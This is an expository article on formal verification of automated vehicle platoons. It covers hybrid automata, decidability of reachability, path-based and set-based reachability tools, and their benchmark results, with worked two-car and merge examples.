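# Verifying Multi-Vehicle Systems That Combine Discrete Decisions, Continuous Control and Communication

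## The system to be verified: decision logic, control and messages in a vehicle platoon

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or trucks that drive close together under automatic control and exchange messages by radio. The short gaps let a lane carry more traffic and reduce air drag. They also mean that a human driver can do almost nothing in an emergency, because at highway speed a car covers six or seven metres in under a quarter of a second. The platoon's builders therefore need some other reason to believe that the vehicles will not hit one another. In formal verification, an engineer models the vehicles, states exactly what must never happen, and tries to prove mathematically that it cannot happen in the model.

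A platoon vehicle is hard to model because it combines discrete decisions, continuous control and communication. Its decision logic is software that chooses among a small number of actions, such as asking to join, leaving, dropping back or braking. These choices are discrete, in that a car either has permission to leave or does not. Its feedback control reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts throttle, brake and steering. These quantities are continuous, and differential equations describe them. Messages between vehicles feed both the decision logic and the control. Some carry requests and permissions to the decision logic, while others carry speeds and accelerations directly to the control laws.

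California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes a full-scale example. In August 1997, eight Buick LeSabres drove in line near San Diego, 6.5 metres apart at every speed up to full highway speed. Each car measured the distance to the car ahead by radar, and received the speed and acceleration of that car and of the lead car by radio 50 times a second. The control law used these measurements to compute an acceleration, which the throttle or brake produced. The cars held their spacing to within 10 centimetres while cruising and 20 centimetres while speeding up or slowing down. For steering, magnetometers under the bumpers detected magnets buried every four feet along the middle of the lane.

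During the demonstration, one car left the platoon and came back. It first informed the lead car, and once it had permission, it and the car behind it dropped back. Then it changed lanes, and the cars at the rear closed up. The decision logic makes the request, messages carry the request and the answer, and the control laws take several seconds to open the gaps. The lane change is safe only if the gaps are open before it begins. If the software treats the command to drop back as if the car had already done so, the car changes lanes too early. This can happen even when the permission and the spacing law are both correct, so an engineer who examined either one alone would find no fault.

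A lost message can also change how the cars move. According to California PATH, when a radio failed, the software widened some of the gaps to as much as 15 metres, and when a car's computer broke down, the car behind detected the failure because the messages stopped.

### The California designs

General Motors and RCA began industrial research on automated highways in the 1950s, and Ohio State University followed in the 1970s, according to *An Automated Highway System as the Platform for Defining Fault Tolerant Automotive Architectures and Design Methods*. A third period, from 1988 to 1998, included the PATH programme (a joint venture of the University of California, the state's transport department and industry) and the national consortium that staged the San Diego event.

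The PATH researchers divided highway control into layers. *An Interface Between Continuous and Discrete-Event Controllers for Vehicle Automation* (Lygeros and Godbole, 1994) describes four of them. A network layer routes traffic across the whole highway system, and a link layer sets a target speed and platoon size for each stretch of road. Below these, a coordination layer arranges manoeuvres between neighbouring platoons by exchanging messages, and a regulation layer turns each manoeuvre into throttle, brake and steering inputs. The coordination layer needed only three manoeuvres: merge, split and lane change. A platoon could take part in only one at a time.

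The design called for about 1 metre between cars in a platoon and about 30 metres between platoons. The lead car's control law set its following distance at 10 metres plus one second's travel, which comes to 30 metres at 20 metres per second. The safety argument for the 1-metre gap was that cars so close together would collide at a low relative speed if a failure made an impact unavoidable. Most later proofs use a stricter safety condition, under which the cars must never touch.

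Most of the difficulty lay in connecting the two lower layers, coordination and regulation. The coordination layer issues commands such as "accelerate to merge", which a control law cannot take as input. Control laws work with distances and speeds, but the coordination protocol needs a signal that the merge has finished. Lygeros and Godbole placed a set of finite state machines between the layers as an interface. The coordination layer leaves a command in a buffer. When the regulation layer is ready, the interface reads the command and starts the matching control law. At the end it returns a success flag, or a failure flag if it had to abandon the manoeuvre as unsafe. Each layer can meanwhile run at its own pace.

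They used COSPAN, a program that examines every sequence of events that a group of interacting finite state machines can generate, to check the order of commands and replies at this interface. They also tested the interface in simulation, which provided the evidence for how the cars moved under those commands.

In *Verified hybrid controllers for automated vehicles*, Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry (1998) used game theory to derive a motion controller that guarantees safety by design, without separate verification afterwards. Campbell, Tuncali and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Concurrency and Reconfiguration in Vehicular Systems*, point out that this work produced provably safe merges and splits but treated the coordination between vehicles informally. The 1994 design had the opposite gap, because its protocol was checked but its motion was not proved safe. A proof that covers both needs a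 model that includes the coordination protocol and the vehicles' motion.

### The hybrid automaton

The usual model is the hybrid automaton, a finite set of modes, each with its own law of continuous motion, and jumps between them. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives a definition whose parts, in the terms used here, are these:

- a finite set of real-valued variables, such as positions, speeds or clock readings;
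- a finite graph whose nodes are the modes and whose edges are the jumps;
- for each mode a flow, which is a condition on the variables and their rates of change, either an equation that fixes the rate or an interval that only bounds it;
- for each mode a mode invariant, the condition that must hold for the system to remain there;
- for each jump a guard, the condition under which the system may take it, and a reset, which fixes the new values of the variables (many jumps leave them unchanged);
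- for each mode an initial condition, which settles where the system may start;
- for each jump an event, a label that lets several automata act together.

Henzinger's first example is a thermostat. With the heater off, the temperature x starts at 20 degrees and falls at the rate 0.1x. The guard for switching on is x < 19, and the mode invariant of the "off" mode is x ≥ 18. So the heater *may* go on once the temperature drops below 19 and *must* go on by the time it reaches 18, which means it switches on between about 0.51 and 1.05 time units after the start. The model does not fix the exact moment because a controller's delays are not known exactly. A proof about the model covers every moment at which the switch could happen.

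A state of the automaton is a mode together with a value for each variable. A run begins in a permitted starting state. At each step, either time passes and the variables follow the flow without breaking the mode invariant, or the automaton jumps, which takes no time. Henzinger discards endless runs in which the total time stays finite, such as one whose jumps come after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. No physical device can behave like that. A model that forces such behaviour can also look safe only because its time never reaches the moment of the crash. Two automata that are each free of this defect may have it when they run together.

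A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at rate 1. It has no variable for speed or distance, but it suits the timing of a message protocol. A jump that sends a request resets a clock to zero, and the guard of another jump lets the car give up when the clock reaches a time limit.

Parallel composition is the system formed when several components run at the same time and synchronise on shared events or messages. Under Henzinger's rules, two automata that share an event must take it together, an event that belongs to only one leaves the other's state unchanged, and time passes equally for both. Another of his examples has three components: a train, a gate and a controller. The train signals its approach 1,000 metres before the gate and travels at 50 metres per second at most. The controller orders the gate down within u seconds of the signal,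 and the gate needs 10 seconds to close from fully open. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres of it. The train needs at least 19.8 seconds to cover the first 990 metres, which leaves 9.8 seconds for the controller. This limit depends on all three components, so it cannot be derived from the controller alone.

The single automaton that represents such a composition is the product automaton. It has one mode for each combination of component modes.

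### Properties and ways to prove them

A safety property is the claim that the system never reaches a bad state, such as a collision. A liveness property is the claim that something good eventually happens, for instance that every car that asks to leave the platoon does so. A finite run that ends in a collision refutes a no-collision property, but no finite run can refute this liveness property because the car might still leave later. Designers want both kinds of property because a platoon that never moves satisfies every no-collision property.

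The reachable set contains all states the system can enter from its permitted starting states. A system is safe exactly when this set contains no bad state, and some tools compute the set directly. *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (Frehse, Abate and colleagues, 2017) describes one such tool, PHAVer, which can compute the set exactly for systems whose dynamics are given as constant bounds on the rates of change. Because the exact computation may never end, PHAVer can instead compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the larger set contains no bad state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because the violation may be a spurious counterexample, one that the real system cannot produce.

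Modellers over-approximate in the same way before running any tool when they replace a complicated differential equation with lower and upper bounds on each variable's rate of change. Henzinger notes that these bounds can approximate the true motion arbitrarily closely if the modeller divides the state space into enough regions and bounds the rates separately in each.

A proof can also use an inductive invariant instead of the reachable set. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every jump and every continuous motion preserves. It therefore holds in every reachable state, and if no bad state satisfies it, the system is safe. The term is easily confused with "mode invariant", which is a condition the modeller assumes as part of the model. A person or a program has to find an inductive invariant and then prove it.

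Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, observes that one bad test run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, and engineers can use it for debugging. Even many good runs are not equally strong evidence of safety, because most such systems have very many states, often uncountably many, and no finite set of tests covers every situation. Nor can an inspector tell that a control choice is safe just by examining the moment it is made, because its safety depends on every state it may lead to later.

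### Two cars, worked by hand

A small model from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, illustrates these definitions. It began as a forum post by mg, *Yet another adaptive cruise controller*, which describes a queue of vehicles. Each vehicle senses the speed of the car in front and matches it, with a sensor error that stays within a fixed interval. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with five to eight cars, but two are enough to show the principle.

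Let g be the gap between the follower and the car ahead. The follower has two modes.

In cruise, the follower tries to match the speed of the car ahead. The gap g would stay constant with a perfect sensor, but because of the sensor error it changes at some rate between −1 and 1. The mode invariant is g ≥ 1, so the follower must leave cruise before the gap falls below 1.

In recover mode, it slows down by e. The same error applies, so g changes at a rate between e − 1 and e + 1. The guard for entering this mode is g < 2. The jump changes the mode but not the cars' positions.

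The bad states are those with g ≤ 0. As with the thermostat, the switch is allowed within a band, here between 2 and 1, and required at one edge of the band.

When e = 2, the gap g grows at a rate between 1 and 3 in recover. The condition g ≥ 1 is then an inductive invariant, provided the cars start at least 1 apart. It holds in cruise because it is that mode's invariant. Jumps between the modes do not change g, and recover preserves the condition because g only increases there. Since g ≥ 1 excludes g ≤ 0, the cars never collide.

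Bu and colleagues do not state when the follower may return to cruise, but the proof by hand holds whatever the condition is and however often the follower switches. It therefore settles the question as Frehse and colleagues posed it in 2017, with no limit on the number of jumps, whereas the 2026 competition only covered runs of at most 30 jumps. The proof also extends to longer queues, because the bounds on the rates apply to each neighbouring pair separately. Longer queues are harder for a tool that works through the combined modes, since eight cars have 256 of them. Two of the four tools in the 2026 competition reported no result at that size.

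If e = 0.9, the gap in recover changes at a rate between −0.1 and 1.9, so it can shrink even while the follower is trying to widen it. Suppose the follower starts in cruise with a gap of 2 that closes at the full rate of 1. After one time unit g = 1, and the follower has to jump to recover. If the gap then shrinks at a rate of 0.1, it reaches 0 ten time units later and the cars touch. The follower cannot prevent this by returning to cruise, because the mode invariant there requires a gap of at least 1.

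The same run exists for every e below 1, and from a gap of 1 it reaches a collision after 1/(1 − e) time units, which is 100 time units for e = 0.99. For e of 1 or more, the gap never shrinks in recover, and the proof for e = 2 applies unchanged. So the deliberate slow-down must be at least as large as the worst error in matching speeds.

A tester could easily miss this collision. Suppose a simulation of the e = 0.9 design draws a new sensor error uniformly between −1 and 1 at every time step. In recover mode, the gap then grows at 0.9 on average and shrinks in only one step out of twenty. To close a gap of 1, the error would have to stay at −1 for ten time units, or average below −0.9 for longer. Practically every simulated trip would end without a collision. But a badly calibrated sensor with a constant error of −1 would cause the collision every time.

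The interval of rates is an over-approximation that admits motions no car can perform, such as a relative speed that flips from −1 to 1 in an instant. The proof for e = 2 still holds for real cars because it covers their motions along with the impossible ones. A collision that depended on impossible motions would be a spurious counterexample, but the one at e = 0.9 requires only a steady sensor error. If the real sensor can be wrong by its maximum for as long as it is in that run, the real car can collide too.

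The model also makes optimistic assumptions, which deserve more suspicion. It assumes that a follower slows down as soon as it enters recover, but a real car takes time. If the follower starts slowing down T time units late, the gap can keep closing at rate 1 and fall to 1 − T. The design with e = 2 therefore tolerates any delay shorter than one time unit but can fail if the delay is one time unit or more. The mode invariant of cruise also assumes that the software always detects in time that the gap has fallen to 1. The model has no run in which the software misses this, so the proof for e = 2 would succeed even if the real software could miss it. Finally, the cars exchange no messages. Each follower relies on its own sensor, so the model includes decision logic and continuous motion but no radio that could fail.

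## Why verification is hard: undecidable questions and the growth of combined states

The safety proof for two cars took only a few lines because a person noticed that g ≥ 1 would work as an inductive invariant. An engineer would rather give any such model to a program and have it decide whether the model is safe. No program can do this for all hybrid automata, and in the 1990s researchers worked out roughly which classes a program can decide. Even when a program could answer the question in principle, it can run out of time or memory because the number of combined modes grows so fast with the number of vehicles.

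### Which models a program can always settle

A question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every input. The question here, called reachability, is whether a given hybrid automaton can get from a permitted starting state to a given bad state.

Reachability is decidable for timed automata because an algorithm can group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many regions. In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) extended this result to clocks that run at different fixed rates, provided that no guard or mode invariant compares one clock with another. Their proof rescales the clocks, so a clock that runs at rate 3 and has to reach 12 is treated as an ordinary clock that has to reach 4. Rescaling fails if the model may compare clocks that run at two different rates, and they proved that reachability is then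 undecidable.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) located the boundary of decidability more precisely in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, which the California PATH programme helped to fund. They studied rectangular automata, where every variable's rate stays within a fixed interval in each mode, and guards and mode invariants compare variables only with constants. A rectangular automaton is initialised if every jump that changes a variable's rate interval also resets that variable to a value chosen from a fixed interval.

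Reachability is decidable for initialised rectangular automata. The proof turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, using two clocks per variable to track its lowest and highest possible values. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata, so an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the model, but every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

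Small extensions to timed automata can make verification undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the model can halt and restart, is enough, whereas earlier proofs needed three. Adding one variable with a constant rate other than 1 is also enough if the model can compare it with a clock or copy its value to another variable. So is requiring one variable to always grow at least as fast as another.

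Most vehicle models fall outside the decidable class because a car cannot reset its position when its software changes mode. When a follower switches from cruise to recover, the gap changes at a different rate but continues from its old value. Even the two-car model is therefore not initialised, so the theorem does not guarantee that a program would finish on it.

### How clocks can carry out a computation

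The undecidability proofs show that a hybrid automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, which is a program with two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or chooses the next instruction based on whether it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for all of them whether they eventually halt.

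In the stopwatch version of the proof, the automaton's mode records which line of the program comes next. A clock c stores a counter value n as the reading 2^(1−n), so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Time passes in rounds of four units, and c resets to zero whenever it reaches 4, so unless the automaton interferes, c has the same reading at the end of a round as at the beginning.

To subtract one from the counter, the automaton has to double c. Suppose the counter is 2, so c is ½ at the start of a round.

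1. In the first round, c reaches 4 after 3½ units and restarts. The automaton starts the stopwatch from zero at that moment, so it reads ½ when the round ends.
2. The automaton halts the stopwatch for the second round until c reaches 4 again. The stopwatch then runs for another half unit and ends the round at 1.
3. In the third round the stopwatch keeps running and reaches 4 after 3 units. The automaton restarts c at that moment, so c reads 1 at the end of the round, which stands for a counter value of 1.

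To add one, the automaton halves c by guessing. It gives a spare clock an arbitrary reading, doubles a copy of that reading by the same procedure, and checks that the result equals c by requiring the two clocks to restart at the same moment. If the guess is right, the run copies the spare clock into c and goes on to the next line; otherwise it gets stuck.

The automaton can therefore reach the mode for the program's final line if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such automata would also decide which programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

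All the clocks in this construction stay between 0 and 4. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, the encoding relies on how finely real numbers can divide an interval, not on how large they become. Capping speeds, distances and times therefore does not make the question decidable. However, a counter value of 50 requires a clock reading of exactly 2^(−49), and no car's hardware can measure time that finely. The theorem is about what the mathematical model allows and does not imply that a real platoon would ever carry out such a computation.

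### What undecidability leaves possible

When verification is undecidable for a class of models, no algorithm can stop with the right answer on every model in the class, though particular models can still be easy to verify. The stopwatch construction uses six variables, so its undecidability result does not apply to the two-car model, whose only variable is the gap.

When the rates have constant bounds and the guards are linear, a program can compute exactly which states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If the system can reach a bad state, such as a collision, the program finds it after finitely many steps. If the system is safe, the program stops if a further step adds no new states, but it may keep adding harmless states forever. While it is running, an engineer cannot tell whether it will ever finish.

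Alur and colleagues give the example of a leaking gas burner. Every leak ends within 1 second, and the burner then does not leak for at least 30 seconds. The claim is that in any period of 60 seconds or more, gas leaks for at most a twentieth of the time. The model needs a stopwatch to add up the leaks, so it belongs to an undecidable class. A forward computation from the starting state never finishes, because each further leak adds new states, and the researchers had to complete it by hand with an induction. A backward computation from the bad states stopped when its seventh round added nothing new, without reaching a starting state, so the claim holds. A forward computation that over-approximated the reachable set also finished, in 0.2 seconds on a workstation of the time.

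Even for a decidable class, the obvious procedure of adding reachable states step by step can run forever. If one clock restarts every time unit and another never restarts, each step adds states with a higher reading on the second clock. Henzinger and colleagues solved this by letting a variable jump to any higher value once it has passed every constant in the model. This adds all the higher values at once, so the procedure stops. The answer does not change, because each guard gives the same result for all of these values.

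Engineers can also ask an easier question by limiting the number of jumps. For a model with constant bounds on its rates, this question is decidable because there are only finitely many sequences of modes to examine. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to examine them.

### How the product automaton grows

Parallel composition multiplies the components' numbers of modes and adds their numbers of variables. If n cars each have two modes and one continuous variable, the product automaton has 2^n modes and n continuous variables. Twenty cars give about a million modes, and thirty give more than a billion.

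Real vehicles usually have more than two modes. A car that can cruise, recover, ask to leave, drop back, change lanes and rejoin has six, and eight such cars have 6^8 = 1,679,616 combined modes. Simplifying each car to three modes before combining them reduces the total to 3^8 = 6,561, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of cars.

The number of jumps also multiplies. In a queue of eight two-mode cars, one car's switch from cruise to recover appears in the product 128 times, once for each combination of the other cars' modes. The order of events multiplies the possibilities further, because if each car switches once, independently of the others, the eight switches can happen in 40,320 orders.

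Continuous variables also make verification harder. A reachable set for eight cars is a region in eight-dimensional space. In *Path-oriented bounded reachability analysis of composed linear hybrid systems*, Bu and Li (2010) say that earlier tools could solve only small problems because computations with such regions are so demanding.

The vehicles are related even when they exchange no messages, so we cannot treat them as unrelated to avoid these difficulties. Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) note in *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* that parallel physical systems always synchronise implicitly because they share the same time.

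### Searching one path at a time

Bu and Li's method avoids building the product. It takes one path through each component, a sequence of modes joined by jumps, and checks whether the components could follow these paths together and end in a bad state. The main unknowns are the dwell times, or how long each component spends in each mode.

The two-car model with e = 0.9 shows how this works. Take the path that starts in cruise with a gap of 2 and then jumps to recover. Let t₁ and t₂ be the dwell times in the two modes, g₁ the gap at the jump and g₂ the gap at the end. The cars collide along this path if the following conditions have a solution with t₁ and t₂ at least zero:

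- 2 − t₁ ≤ g₁ ≤ 2 + t₁, from the rates in cruise;
- 1 ≤ g₁ ≤ 2, from the mode invariant and the guard (with ≤ in place of <, which linear programming does not handle);
- g₁ − 0.1t₂ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₁ + 1.9t₂, from the rates in recover;
- g₂ ≤ 0, because the cars touch.

One solution is t₁ = 1, g₁ = 1, t₂ = 10 and g₂ = 0, which is the collision found earlier by hand. With e = 2, the third condition becomes g₁ + t₂ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₁ + 3t₂. Then g₂ is at least 1, so the conditions have no solution and this path cannot end in a collision.

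All the conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can check whether they can be met together. When there are several components, each has its own dwell times, and further equations require the total time to be the same for every component. If two cars share an event, such as a message that grants permission, the dwell times before that event must add up to the same total for both. No equation fixes the order of jumps that share no event, so a single linear program covers every order.

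Bu and Li built this method into a tool called BACH and tested it on a train, a gate and a controller. When the three components repeated their cycle 90 times, the check took about three minutes. With 250 repetitions, the linear program had 19,513 constraints and 6,006 variables, and the solver needed about 52 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. This check covered only one very long path per component. To verify a system up to a given number of jumps, a tool must also rule out every other path within that limit.

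Current tools use a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical formulas, to propose the paths. The formula describes the modes and jumps of each component and ignores the continuous motion. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) illustrates the reduction in work with three objects that move on a grid of six cells. The product has 216 modes and 1,164 jumps. Within five jumps, 14 paths lead from the start to the unsafe mode, many of which differ only in the order of independent jumps. The paper's algorithm reduces the 14 paths to two, and along one of these it computes reachable states for only 10 of the 216 modes.

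SAT-Reach, a tool for affine dynamics, includes this algorithm. In affine dynamics, a variable's rate of change can depend linearly on the current values of the variables, as it may when a car brakes harder as the gap shrinks. The dwell times then no longer obey linear conditions, so the algorithm over-approximates the states along each path. It returns "safe" if no path within the limit reaches a bad state, and "unknown" otherwise, because the violation may be a spurious counterexample.

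Brieger and colleagues argue that methods that unroll the behaviour of parallel components either eventually return to a product automaton or only postpone dealing with the exponentially many orders of events. This criticism applies only partly to path-based tools, since one check can cover many orders, but the number of different paths still grows exponentially. In a queue of eight cars, there are already 256 choices of which cars switch to recover once.

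### Results from the 2026 competition

Bu and colleagues ran four tools on the cruise-controller model with five to eight cars. BACH and SAT-Reach search along paths. XSpeed computes reachable states in parallel on several processor cores, and StochasticBarrier.jl sets up one linear program over the whole graph of modes. The table gives computation times in seconds for an intended limit of 30 jumps, with the number of jumps in brackets where a tool covered fewer.

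| Cars | Modes | BACH, safe (e = 2) | BACH, unsafe (e = 0.9) | StochasticBarrier.jl, safe | SAT-Reach, safe | XSpeed, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 274.77 (3) | 275.7 (2) |
| 6 | 64 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 142.6 (2) | 124.77 (1) |
| 7 | 128 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.28 | no result | no result |
| 8 | 256 | 1.08 | 0.13 | 1.39 | no result | no result |

Going from five cars to eight multiplied the number of modes by eight, but BACH's time on the safe versions only tripled. SAT-Reach and XSpeed covered between one and three jumps in several minutes and produced no result for the unsafe versions. Both are built for affine dynamics, so they use methods that take more computation than this model requires.

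Other models in the competition had far more modes. These are the times in seconds for safe versions, again with the number of jumps in brackets where a tool stopped short of the limit:

| System | Modes | BACH | SAT-Reach | StochasticBarrier.jl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation over TTEthernet | 4,194,304 | 0.10 | no result | no result |
| FDDI network with 8 stations | 1,679,616 | 0.04 | 0.74 | no result |
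| Nuclear reactor with 10 control rods | 649,539 | 0.68 | 3.21 | no result |
| Heater with 6 temperature detectors | 1,458 | 23.38 | 439.48 (12) | no result |
| Robot in a four-dimensional grid | 81 | 37.87 | 345.64 (15) | 0.004 |

The number of modes is a poor guide to how long BACH takes. It needed a tenth of a second for a product with four million modes and 38 seconds for a single automaton with 81. This is probably because its work depends on how many candidate paths it has to rule out, and a system can have millions of modes but few paths to the bad one. StochasticBarrier.jl, by contrast, slowed sharply as the system grew. It was almost instant on the robot, but on the reactor its time rose from 10 seconds with eight rods to 105 seconds with nine, and it had no result for ten.

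Most of these results cover at most 30 jumps, and those for the heater cover at most 20. Across a queue of eight cars, 30 jumps in total are not enough for every car to enter *recover* and return to *cruise* twice. A verdict of "safe" therefore does not cover the rest of a long journey unless someone finds an argument that extends it. BACH can sometimes construct such an argument from the parts of paths that it has proved impossible.

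Each team also ran its tool on its own machine, so small differences between the times mean little. BACH used a desktop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and StochasticBarrier.jl used a cloud server with 167 gigabytes.

The most serious limit is that SAT-Reach and XSpeed cannot handle a rate that varies within an interval, so for the cruise controller and several other models the teams replaced the interval with a constant, which can take any value in the interval but does not change during a run. In the cruise controller, this fixed a sensor error that could originally vary throughout the journey. The collision at e = 0.9 still occurs because it needs only a steady error of −1, but a collision that required the error to change partway would disappear from the model. A "safe" result from these two tools therefore covers fewer behaviours than the original problem includes.

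### Two correct parts that collide together

Checking each vehicle separately avoids the large number of combined states, but it can fail, as the following hypothetical example shows. A platoon opens a 17-metre gap for a car joining from the next lane. The car is 5 metres long, so when it moves into the middle of the gap, it has 6 metres of free space in front and 6 behind.

The specification requires the leader to send permission only when the gap is fully open. The leader must then keep the gap open until it receives the message "merged" or 10 seconds have passed, after which it orders the car behind the gap to close up. Without the time limit, a single lost message could leave the gap open forever.

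The joining car's specification also looks sensible. The car must not start changing lanes until it has permission and its own sensors confirm that the gap is open. Once it starts, it must finish within 6 seconds and then send "merged".

Suppose the leader sends permission at time 0, but the joining car starts only at 7 seconds, because the message arrived late or because the car had to match the platoon's speed first. The gap is still open, so the car may go. At 10 seconds it is halfway into the lane, but the leader has heard nothing and orders the gap closed. The car behind has received no message about the new car in front of it, so it closes the 6 metres of free space at 3 metres per second. The cars touch at 12 seconds, one second before the joining car would have finished.

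Both parts met their specifications. The leader held the gap for the full 10 seconds, and the joining car had permission, checked the gap and was on course to finish in time. The failure depends on how long after permission is sent the lane change starts, and neither specification limits this delay. If the delay is at most 4 seconds, the joining car always finishes before the leader's time limit expires.

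The dangerous state is the mode of the product automaton in which the leader is closing the gap while the other car is changing lanes. Neither car's own automaton contains that combination, so checking them separately would not reveal it. A path-based tool could find it without building the product. It would take the leader's path from holding the gap to closing it and the other car's path from waiting to changing lanes, then solve for the time spent in each mode. A waiting time of 7 seconds satisfies all the conditions.

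The designers could put an expiry time in the permission message and forbid the joining car to start more than 4 seconds after the leader sent the message. This works only if the two cars' clocks agree. If the joining car counts from the moment the message arrives, its count leaves out the unknown time the message spent in transit.

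## Computing every state the vehicles can reach

BACH's linear programs do not work for affine dynamics, such as those of a follower that brakes harder as the gap shrinks. The usual alternative is to compute the states reachable from the whole set of permitted starting states.

### One time step after another

The program keeps a set of states together with the mode they belong to, and works as follows:

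1. It represents the starting states as a set, for example all gaps between 5 and 7 metres combined with all closing speeds up to 1 metre per second.
2. It computes an enclosure of every state the vehicles can pass through during a short time step.
3. It checks whether this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set.
4. It intersects the enclosure with the guard of each jump. If they overlap, it applies the jump's reset to the overlap and saves the result as a new starting set in the new mode.
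5. It keeps the states that still satisfy the mode invariant and takes the next time step, until it reaches a time limit. Then it treats each saved set in the same way.

If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the time limit. An overlap may be a spurious counterexample.

The method works best for linear dynamics, x' = Ax + Bu. Here x lists the continuous variables, A and B are fixed matrices, and u is an input such as the lead car's acceleration, which the engineer knows only to lie within some range. For a time step δ, the sets follow the recursion

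Rₖ₊₁ = e^(Aδ) Rₖ ⊕ V

where Rₖ contains the states reachable at time kδ. The matrix e^(Aδ) takes any state to the one that follows it δ later when there is no input. V contains every effect the input can have within one step, and ⊕ adds each point of one set to each point of the other. The program computes e^(Aδ) and V once and reuses them at every step.

This recursion gives the states only at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and the cars could touch in between. To cover a whole step, the program takes the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step (the smallest convex set containing both) and enlarges it. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, identify three sources of error in this kind of algorithm: the input can vary during the step, the states follow curves between the two ends,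 and the program replaces the hull with a simpler shape. They prove that the computed set converges to the exact reachable set as the time step shrinks to zero.

### Boxes, zonotopes and support functions

How much error builds up depends on how the program stores a set. Let d be the amount by which a gap exceeds its target, in metres, and v the closing speed in metres per second. Suppose the follower accelerates by 1 metre per second squared for every metre of excess, so that d' = −v and v' = d. Nothing damps this motion, so the gap oscillates around its target forever. This would be a poor controller, but the arithmetic is simple because e^(Aδ) rotates the plane of d and v by the angle δ.

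Let d and v both start between −1 and 1, which is a square. A time step of π/4, about 0.79 seconds, rotates the square by 45 degrees:

d₁ = 0.707(d − v), v₁ = 0.707(d + v)

A box stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and after this step both variables range from −1.41 to 1.41. The true set is now a diamond, so the box around it has corners that no car can reach. At one corner the gap is 1.41 metres too short and closing at 1.41 metres per second, but a real car with that gap has a closing speed of zero. The next step starts from the larger box and extends the bounds to ±2, and each further step multiplies them by 1.41 again. After eight steps, which is one full swing, the real states are back in the original square, but the box allows errors of ±16 metres. With a target gap of 6 metres, the analysis would report a possible collision at the sixth step, although the real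 gap never falls more than 1.41 metres short.

Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Shorter time steps make it worse here, because the program draws a new box more often. Halving the step widens the bounds after one swing to about ±72 metres. Shorter steps do reduce the error from curved motion. The hull of the square and the diamond is an octagon, and the real paths bulge 0.11 metres beyond its sides. Halving the step reduces this bulge to 0.03 metres.

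A zonotope avoids the wrapping in this example. It is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point obtained by adding to the centre each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The starting square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rotation turns them into (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which describe the diamond exactly, and after every second step they describe the original square again. Adding V is also exact, because the program appends V's generators to the list. But the list then grows at every step, so the program eventually has to replace many generators with a few larger ones, which brings back some of the error.

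A support function gives the distance a set extends in a chosen direction. To find the worst shortfall in the gap, the program needs only the direction in which d decreases. It can rotate that direction backwards and measure the starting square along it, without storing the sets in between. For the shortfall after eight steps, it gets exactly 1 metre. This works very well when the safety property concerns one quantity out of thousands, but less well at a jump, because the program needs a complete set to start from in the new mode and has measured the old set in only a few directions.

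### Errors from jumps and nonlinear motion

A guard usually contains only part of a zonotope, and that part is generally not a zonotope, so the program has to enclose it in a new one. A large set also takes several time steps to cross a guard, and each step produces another starting set in the next mode. The number of sets can multiply at every jump if the program follows them separately, but merging them into one adds states that no run reaches.

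In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) measured how much error repeated jumps can add. Their tool, also called Verse, encloses the states in a new box at each jump. They modelled a controller that reads its sensor 100 times a second, and ran the model for one second. The final set was 1.21 times as wide as the starting set when they treated the readings as part of the continuous motion, and 105 times as wide when they modelled each reading as a jump. Modelling the readings as jumps also made the computation take 16 times as long.

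Nonlinear motion adds further error. A car's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so no single matrix describes a time step. Some tools replace the motion with a linear approximation and add a bound on the difference. This bound grows with the size of the set, and a larger bound makes the next set larger. Splitting the starting set reduces this growth, but halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces. Other tools use Taylor models, which describe the final state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the remaining error. A Taylor model can represent a curved set, so it often needs less splitting.

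### What happens after the time limit

A "safe" result covers only the time the program has computed. If a gap of 10 metres shrinks by 1 centimetre per second, the platoon passes a 20-second check and a 10-minute check, but the cars collide after 1,000 seconds.

The result holds for all time if the latest set lies inside sets already computed for the same mode, because the vehicles can then reach no new states. This requires that the dynamics and the range of the inputs do not change over time. For the swinging gap, the check succeeds after two steps, a quarter of a full swing, when the program uses zonotopes. With a less exact method, the new set tends to extend slightly beyond the earlier ones, and the check fails unless the controller damps the motion enough to offset the error.

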